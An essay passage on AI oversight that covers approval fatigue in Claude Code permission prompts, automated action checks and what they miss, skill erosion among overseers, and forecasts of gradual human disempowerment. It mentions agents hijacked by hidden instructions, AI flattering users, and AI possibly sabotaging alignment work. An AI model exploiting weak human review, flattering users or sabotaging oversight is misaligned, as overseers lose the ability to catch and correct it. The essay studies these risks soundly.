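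*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) provides independent evidence on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question that many human teams had already studied. The human researchers' own attitudes to immigration were a major reason their estimates differed. When a prompt gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view, their average estimates barely moved. The agents were thus less prone to this human bias, but a researcher with good reasons for her assumptions may have to specify the method herself instead of only stating the assumptions.

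### Whose recommendation was it?

After the trial, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

KIberblick's headline conclusion, that the experts followed the agent without noticing, goes slightly beyond what the trial shows. People asked to justify a choice usually give reasons without saying where they heard them, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly. They may simply have found the agent's arguments convincing. But many of them would apparently have found the opposite arguments just as convincing if the coin had landed the other way, so their reasons could support the option they chose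 without explaining why they chose it over the alternative.

Experts also denied influences on their judgement before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. Turner argues that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

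People can follow an AI system's advice without being disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Someone who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but not, on this definition, any power. An analyst with no view on how to weight farms of different sizes may likewise lose no power by accepting a sound argument. But if she thinks that small farms matter as much as large ones, and weights them by production because the agent suggested it, her report no longer reflects her values.

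Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. The most common severe risk, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Risks were concentrated in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, where some users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it. Most of the study's ratings measure only potential harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did afterwards. The findings are still reassuring about extreme cases, but they are less relevant to the analysts, whose conversations would have looked like ordinary technical work.

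Users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, so satisfaction is a poor warning sign. The same problem arose in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which AI agents bought and sold goods for the company's staff, who did not approve individual deals once trading began. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people represented by a stronger model got better prices, while instructions to bargain hard or be friendly barely mattered. Yet both groups rated the fairness of their deals almost equally, with averages of 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger one.

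### A hundred requests for permission

Judgement calls have no correct answer, so the trial could not test whether people catch an agent's mistakes. Better evidence comes from the permission prompts in Claude Code, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

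That figure alone does not show that users are careless, since most commands are probably safe. To find out whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and included among their prompts one request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the request did no damage. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked it.

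Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check, a program that classifies each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures also imply how often the two agreed:

| | Person approved | Person blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

In this test, people caught 6 of the program's 116 misses. Requiring both the program and a person to approve every command would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 1,053 people would have had to read every prompt.

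Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up. Part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But a reviewer who has just approved 50 harmless commands also has less reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

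Many users have stopped reading the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules approving some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Users treat whole plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to read, but what the user knows probably matters more. A programmer may be unable to tell whether an obscure command is safe, but she knows what she wanted to build. Like the applicant who knows that a debt record is out of date, she has information that the machine lacks. Some users may also have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it needed correcting, so 39% is not the share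 of plans that were bad.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so its results need more scrutiny than an outsider's would. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than a programmer protecting her company's data. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the check blocked by mistake in the same test, and without that figure a high score is hard to interpret, because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

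Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because people chose which mode to use, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, and because another AI model graded the harm.

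Willison (2026), an independent developer, comments on the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that constant requests for approval do not make people safer, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more outside confirmation that it can stop attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. That limit works even when both the person and the check fail, as price bands do on an exchange at night.

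### Approving less and interrupting more

If people approve commands badly, they might do better by reviewing fewer of them individually and watching for trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that users of Claude Code move in this direction as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

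Whether this counts as lost control depends on what the user could have done with the approvals she gave up. The results from the 1,053 testers suggest that she would have missed most dangerous commands anyway, so she gave up little. When she interrupts the agent, it is usually because she has noticed something and wants a different outcome. This resembles the contingent delegation that Aghion and Tirole describe, which works only if she finds out in time and can reverse the damage without too much difficulty or expense.

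Programming often meets both conditions, because programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can test whether a change works, but deleting a company's only copy of its customer records meets neither. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. The February study also covered agents that other developers had built on Claude, outside Claude Code. Gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that 80% of these agents' actions had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had some human involvement. That involvement could range from careful review to clicking through every prompt.

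The figures on interruptions also do not show whether the interruptions were right. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often, and people who keep using a tool may always have differed from those who give it up. Still, the pattern looks more like users stepping in at better moments than like users losing control, at least for mistakes that someone can see and undo.

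Judgement calls are harder to supervise in this way. When the agent in the trial proposed measuring yield per hectare, nothing had gone wrong, so an analyst watching for trouble had no reason to interrupt. A reviewer who checked only for errors would also have approved the result. Control over such choices depends on someone recognising that there is a choice to make, and the agent rarely pointed this out.

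### What happens to the overseer's skill

Spotting a mistake also takes knowledge that people mostly get by doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves operators to watch the machine and step in when it fails. They then get little practice at the task, but the failures they have to handle are unusual and demand more skill than the routine work did. Watching is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

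The problem may not show in the first generation of overseers. Bainbridge worried that automated plants supervised by their former manual operators were "riding on their skills". Those operators could supervise the machines well, but their successors would never have run a plant by hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies Bainbridge's phrase to computer security. Programmers who learned to code before 2023 may be in the same position today as those first operators.

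Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that worse oversight could also make the agents worse through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thought. This is plausible, and the high ratings for risky conversations in *Who's in Charge?* fit it, but nobody has yet shown the full cycle in a deployed agent.

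Their slogan also covers two different problems, approval fatigue and lost skill. Testers who block fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts still know how to program, but they are probably tired or bored, and a break might restore their attention. Lost skill takes longer to appear and to repair, so evidence of approval fatigue is not evidence of lost skill.

The best evidence on lost skill comes from outside software. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites studies of pilots and of doctors who perform colonoscopies. At four Polish centres, doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to spot them, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. A 2014 simulator study found that airline pilots' physical skills for flying by hand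 were mostly intact, but that the pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A later study found that physical skills had faded as well. The 2014 result is more worrying for agents, because their overseers need to understand a situation more than they need physical skill.

Most of the evidence on programmers is about learning. Anthropic ran a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about concepts they had used minutes earlier, and did not finish the coding task significantly faster. People who asked the AI for explanations learned more than those who only had it write code. The trial shows that people can complete a task without learning what they would need to check it, though it cannot show that experienced engineers forget what they know. The result is more credible because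 Anthropic had a commercial interest in the opposite one.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts possible risks of workplace agents and finds that the largest kind of skill erosion is the loss of oversight, where workers stop questioning what an agent produces. This accounted for 1,420 scenarios, or 17% of the total. Because the scenarios are hypothetical, the 17% doesn't measure how often this happens.

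One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for habits to keep up. The February data support the objection more than this reply suggests, since experienced users had already changed how they supervise. But those users had adapted to mistakes they could see, and people who have lost the relevant skill notice fewer mistakes.

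### Keeping people able to disagree

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both agents and the organisations that use them. To save reviewers' attention, an agent could finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, and automated checks could handle whatever needs no human judgement. Claude Code has an automated check of this kind, so the company's solution overlaps with its critics'. A firm could also rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and ensure that whoever approves the work does not gain from approving it.

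Other proposals would make people think before they see the agent's answer. An analyst could write down which measure of productivity she prefers and why, or ask for the strongest case for both options. Herdagdelen and colleagues make similar suggestions. These steps may have only a modest effect, since analysts in the trial who had already taken a position gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But a written record would at least show that they had changed their minds, which their later explanations mostly did not.

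A firm can also measure oversight directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its reviewers catch, as the test with 1,053 people did on a large scale. This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who expect planted errors may learn to look for little else.

Practice without AI is the most direct way to preserve skill, but it makes people slower in the short term. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that has to decide how much human skill to keep for when AI fails. As AI improves, it fails less often, and the skill becomes harder to maintain. A firm also risks losing its investment in a worker's skill if the worker leaves. Some firms invest anyway. Shell, for example, requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI on it.

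## A fully automated economy with human owners: the forecasts

A firm has reason to keep its employees in practice only while it expects to need them, and some forecasters think this need will end. They expect machines to do nearly all the work and make most decisions, while people still own the companies, elect the governments and sign whatever requires a signature. Forecasters have argued since long before today's AI about whether this formal authority would still give people any effective control.

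### From Kaczynski to the production web

The best-known early version comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people. In his 1995 manifesto, he argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated for people to run. They would neither hand over power deliberately nor lose it in a machine revolt, but the machines would end up "in effective control", because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the passage famous by quoting it in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but saw some merit in the reasoning.

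However, depending on machines does not by itself give them control. People depend on electricity grids, for example, without being controlled by them. People would lose control in the way Kaczynski described only if they also lost the ability to redirect the machines without shutting them down. Kaczynski also allowed for another outcome, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

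Even the elite might not be safe, as the ecologist Salvador Pueyo argued in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). The thought experiment assumes that AI does exactly what markets reward, with few laws in the way. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − depreciation − taxes

Competition favours firms that keep more of what they earn, so paying dividends puts a firm at a disadvantage, just as paying wages does. Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earns 10% a year on its capital. One pays 4% to its shareholders and grows by 6%, while the other has no owners to pay and grows by 10%. After 30 years, the ownerless firm is three times as large.

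The example leaves out how firms begin. People invest because they expect a return, and an ownerless firm still needs a way to get its first machines. A shareholder loses nothing when a firm reinvests its profits well, as long as she can sell her shares. Pueyo's argument is therefore a concern for owners only if firms accumulate wealth that no person can claim.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how ordinary business decisions might lead to a fully automated economy. His "production web" scenario comes from a paper he wrote with Stuart Russell, and is quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In it, companies automate their operations to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because they close deals faster. Eventually these companies supply everything they need from one another, and have no workers or customers whose welfare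 affects their profits. Each manager's decision is reasonable at the time, and no machine has to seize power. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would die out after gradually ceding control in some such way. That number is a personal judgement, and the scenario leaves unexplained why the companies' human owners would let them stop serving people.

### An economy that needed people

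Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. They do it partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If machines replace that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
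4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, machines may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and laws decide who makes money.
6. If the systems drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to feed themselves.

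The argument rests mainly on the idea that economies have served people because they depended on people's work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A café sells people coffee because they can pay, and they can pay mostly because somebody needs their work, so they get coffee even if neither the café nor their employers care about them.

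This also answers people who say that control was always an illusion. Garfinkel thinks humanity never controlled its long-run future, and Mechanize's founders think humanity's technology will develop in much the same way whatever anyone decides. Even if both are right, the harm to people was limited while the economy depended on their work. Farming spread without anyone choosing it and probably made people shorter, but a farming society that starved its farmers would soon have lost to its neighbours. If people never had control, being needed was most of the protection they had, and full automation would remove it.

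Being needed is an imperfect protection, since slave owners needed their slaves. It helps people who can withhold something, such as workers who can strike or customers who can shop elsewhere. It is also not the only protection, because pensioners in rich countries live fairly well without working. But pensioners have always lived alongside a working generation that expected to retire one day, so their comfort is weak evidence about a world in which nobody works.

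Governments have also needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders that they could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens more easily because it doesn't depend on their taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, goes too far in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent oil money on raising living standards, but neither lets voters choose its ruler. These countries are better evidence that people can live well with little influence. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still relies on its citizens' work.

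Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of comfort and lost influence "relative disempowerment". The economist Restrepo (2025) models how it could happen. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and workers' share of national income tends to zero. For example, if total wages stay at 60 while income from machines grows from 40 to 5,940, workers' share falls from 60% to 1%, although no worker has become poorer. In "absolute disempowerment", machines also outbid people for land, energy and materials, so people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy.

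Redistribution might prevent that, but it would make people dependent on whoever controls the state. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see it as moving the problem from the economy to politics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A parliament could still be meeting after people had lost those means.

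### When it pays not to check

Owners who want to stay in charge may still stop checking what their machines do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why by comparing two costs. In the simplest version of their model:

cost of automating a task = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost of checking it = expert's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ expert's experience

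More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate but doesn't lower the cost of checking the work, which depends on scarce experts and on how long mistakes stay hidden. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show up. As automation gets cheaper, more tasks are therefore cheap enough to automate but too expensive to check.

Firms may automate those tasks anyway. Suppose that a person charges $500 for a safety report. An AI system writes one for $5, and an expert charges $600 to check it. Of the AI's reports, 2% contain a mistake that does $50,000 of damage, or $1,000 per report on average. Assume that the person makes no mistakes and the expert catches them all. The firm's average cost then depends on how much of the damage it has to pay for:

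| Who writes and who checks | Firm pays for all damage | Firm pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the report | $500 | $500 |
| AI writes it, an expert checks it | $605 | $605 |
| AI writes it, nobody checks it | $1,005 | $105 |

A firm that pays for all the damage keeps the person. A firm that pays for a tenth uses the AI unchecked, although the total cost, including the damage to others, is still $1,005. In general, checking AI output costs a firm more than it saves when:

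cost of checking > chance of a mistake × damage × share of the damage the firm pays

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to get harder. People become experts partly by doing routine work, which firms automate first. In the model, if people spend half as much time on routine work and practice combined, the stock of experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. Experts who correct an AI system's work also produce the data that developers use to automate the experts' jobs.

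The model is a theory, and nobody has estimated how large these effects are. Its most doubtful assumption is that people have to do the checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may miss the same mistakes as the system it checks. That is a real danger, but an imperfect automated check can still be much better than a tired person. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is also easy to check even if it was hard to do.

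The model is most convincing where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like, or where mistakes take years to appear. It also includes something governments can change, the share of the damage that firms pay for. Stricter liability would raise that share and give firms a reason to check more or automate less.

### Does ownership keep people in control?

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, that owning the machines that produce everything may not protect people. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and a firm hold on parliament, but lost its leading position to entrepreneurs who had started with far less.

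Land had been the main form of capital, but most of the growth was in mills, mines and railways, which landowners understood less well. They couldn't buy a share of every new business, because successful founders often expanded out of their own profits. Landowners who did invest knew less about the business than the people running it, much like the scattered shareholders Berle and Means described in 1932. Many landowning families stayed rich, and their descendants have medicine and comforts that no duke had in 1750, but they no longer run the country.

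The comparison may not carry over to AI, because the entrepreneurs who overtook the landowners had scarce skills to offer. If AI supplies such skills, a talented person without money has less to bargain with, and old fortunes may last longer. Similarly, *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* argues that replacing labour with AI would entrench those who already hold power and give society less reason to care about everyone else.

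A simple illustration shows how ownership and control could separate. Suppose that people actively direct 95% of all wealth, which grows by 10% a year because human decisions take time. Machines reinvest the other 5% automatically, and it grows by 20%:

| Year | Directed by people | Reinvested automatically | Share directed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 246 | 31 | 89% |
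| 20 | 639 | 192 | 77% |
| 30 | 1,658 | 1,187 | 58% |
| 40 | 4,300 | 7,349 | 37% |

Machines direct more than half of the wealth after about 34 years. By then, the wealth people direct has grown about twenty-five-fold, from 95 to about 2,400, so they would hardly feel they were losing anything.

The result depends on a gap in growth of ten percentage points a year that lasts for decades. If the automatic wealth grew by 12% a year instead of 20%, people would still direct 90% of the total after 40 years. The illustration also assumes that returns don't fall as the automatic wealth grows, that nobody taxes it, and that no money moves between it and the wealth people direct. A yearly tax of about 8% on the automatic wealth would cancel its faster growth.

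People who direct their own wealth could keep up by handing it to the machines too. They would stay rich, but the share of wealth that people direct would shrink even faster. They would still own the money, as investors in index funds do today, and could in principle take back control of it. The share directed by people therefore measures who makes the decisions, not whose interests those decisions serve.

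*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for such an economy, in which AI systems run corporations that people own. It answers the fear of disempowerment partly by noting that the income from automation has to go to someone. Owners also have good reason to stop an AI system from spending the company's money on its own goals, though they can do so only if they notice.

Most people would not be such owners. ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth* cites figures from *The Wall Street Journal* showing that the richest tenth of American households hold about 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half about 1%. Even if ownership did preserve control, it would do so only for a minority, and the rest would have to rely on their votes.

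### Could handing over decisions increase control?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thinks this minority is the more likely danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems can't own property, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems could earn wages, those wages might fall to the cost of running them because they are cheap to copy, and governments could tax anything above that. Competition would not force anyone to give AI systems property either, since an owner can let AI run her business without oversight and still collect the profits.

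Davidson guesses that if developers make AI reliably do what people want, everybody losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people want. He finds it hard to see how a few dozen political and business leaders would all lose power by competing with one another when truthful AI advisers could warn them. These leaders would be the elite Kaczynski described, and their keeping power would be little comfort to everyone else.

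He also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control. Aghion and Tirole's model supports this. A superior who has a 10% chance of understanding her options gets her favourite project 10% of the time if she works alone. If she has a subordinate who shares her preferences exactly and has a 90% chance of understanding the options, she gets it 91% of the time, mostly by approving proposals she hasn't examined. She has effective control as long as the subordinate's proposals would change if her preferences did.

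It is hard for a superior to know whether her subordinate wants what she wants. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people whose agents got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair as other people rated theirs. Davidson's claim that owners will keep the income also assumes that their property rights will hold. Jan Kulveit replies in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often a database entry, and its value depends on the state's ability and willingness to enforce it.

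Davidson's most original objection is that gradual disempowerment requires AI systems to be imperfectly aligned, and so somewhat unreliable, for years without actively seizing power. He doubts that this could last, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. Those systems would either be good enough to help solve the problem or bad enough to sabotage the work, which is the more familiar danger of an AI takeover.

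He then describes how the middle state might persist after all. Companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down distant risks because users prefer it, and people adopt beliefs that justify their choices. Some evidence supports the first step, as Claude's users gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that risked disempowering them. Sharma and colleagues suggest how the effect could spread through the economy. People will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are faster, while their work drifts from what their human members value, competition will spread the drift.

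### Waiting until the problem appears

Davidson would leave much of this work for later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI will help them solve it. His case is strongest for harm that people can see, such as rising food prices.

Some changes may be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which some firms use only people and others only machines. Suppose that the human firms make a product for $10 and the machine firms make it for $11. Machines can improve for years without anyone losing a job, but once the machine firms' cost falls below $10, the human firms may all fail together. If firms mix people and machines, the model can produce a smooth decline instead.

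The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that would slow the process. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička expects organised conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who lose by it, with different results in America, Europe and China. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that fear of advanced AI could change its development before it arrives.

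This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which decline is smooth and worldwide. It is less convincing as reassurance, because resistance can fail. The machine-breakers did not save the hand-loom weavers, and conflict could also end with a stronger state and weaker citizens. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people are most able to resist early on, when the harm is hardest to see. That is the best argument against waiting, even if we would know more later.

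Recent government actions support both sides. Regulators limited price swings after the 2010 flash crash, and New York banned rent-setting software that pools landlords' data. But the EU postponed its human-oversight duties for high-risk AI a week before they were due to apply. Governments do respond to problems, but not always before the systems have become hard to remove.

### Economists' doubts

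Many economists doubt that capital will displace labour. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* explains that the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute machines for workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Most estimates are well below 1.

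The elasticity makes a large difference to capital's share of income. Suppose that share is 40% and firms then double the number of machines per worker. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines become so much cheaper relative to workers that capital's share falls to 25%. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to about 49%. But the estimates come from machines that needed people to run them, so while they are good evidence about adding more of the same machines, they are much weaker evidence about machines that could run a factory alone.

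Economists also point to comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, its time would be limited, so people could still do the work where its lead was smallest. Kulveit answers that AI can be copied, so nobody would pay a person more than the cost of running another copy. That cost could be a tiny fraction of today's minimum wage. This argument depends on computing power being plentiful. In Restrepo's model, computing is valuable enough that total wages don't fall below their earlier level, even though their share of income vanishes.

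The forecast of falling wages also depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can get. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* points out that the only wage chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. That scenario assumes a limit, so machines eventually master every task. In another, there are always harder tasks, and people keep their share of income at least for a while.

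Kulveit complains that economists assume away the questions that matter, such as whether AI will own capital. If a forecast ignores ten such questions, and each independently has a 40% chance of overturning it, the forecast has only a 0.6% chance of holding. The same arithmetic applies to his own argument. If it depends on six independent claims that are each 80% likely, there is only a 26% chance that all six are true.

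### Evidence from 2026

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some technology executives and investors expect mass unemployment within a few years, and that many economists take the idea seriously. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement so far, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Catalini and colleagues, who had cited 16% from an earlier study, worry about where future experts will come from. The employment gap fits that worry, but does not show that anyone has become worse at checking machines.

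Wages and jobs are also an indirect measure of control. Kulveit and colleagues would rather track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. There is still little evidence of that kind. METR saw no sign that leading AI companies had left their research agendas or budgets to agents, which counts against the idea that people have already given up the largest decisions. The analysts who followed their agent's hidden coin flips are evidence of lost control, because the flips largely determined their choices even though they kept the right to decide.

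### Markets that people could steer

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that people design the markets in which AI agents trade. They expect that a vast agent economy will otherwise develop unplanned and closely connected to the human one. Such a design could limit exchange between the two, so that a crash among agents would not immediately wipe out people's savings. It could also give each person's agent the same budget to bid for scarce resources, direct agents towards public goals and keep records that show who is responsible for what an agent does.

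Such rules, like the price bands on stock exchanges, would work without anyone having to react in time. People would have effective control over the rules even if they could not follow the trades. But the rules would have to withstand competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more profit a restriction costs, the harder firms will try to get round it, and a country that restricts its agents may lose business to one that doesn't.

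Equal budgets would not make the agents equal either. Someone with a weaker agent could do worse in trade after trade and still think the market had treated them fairly.
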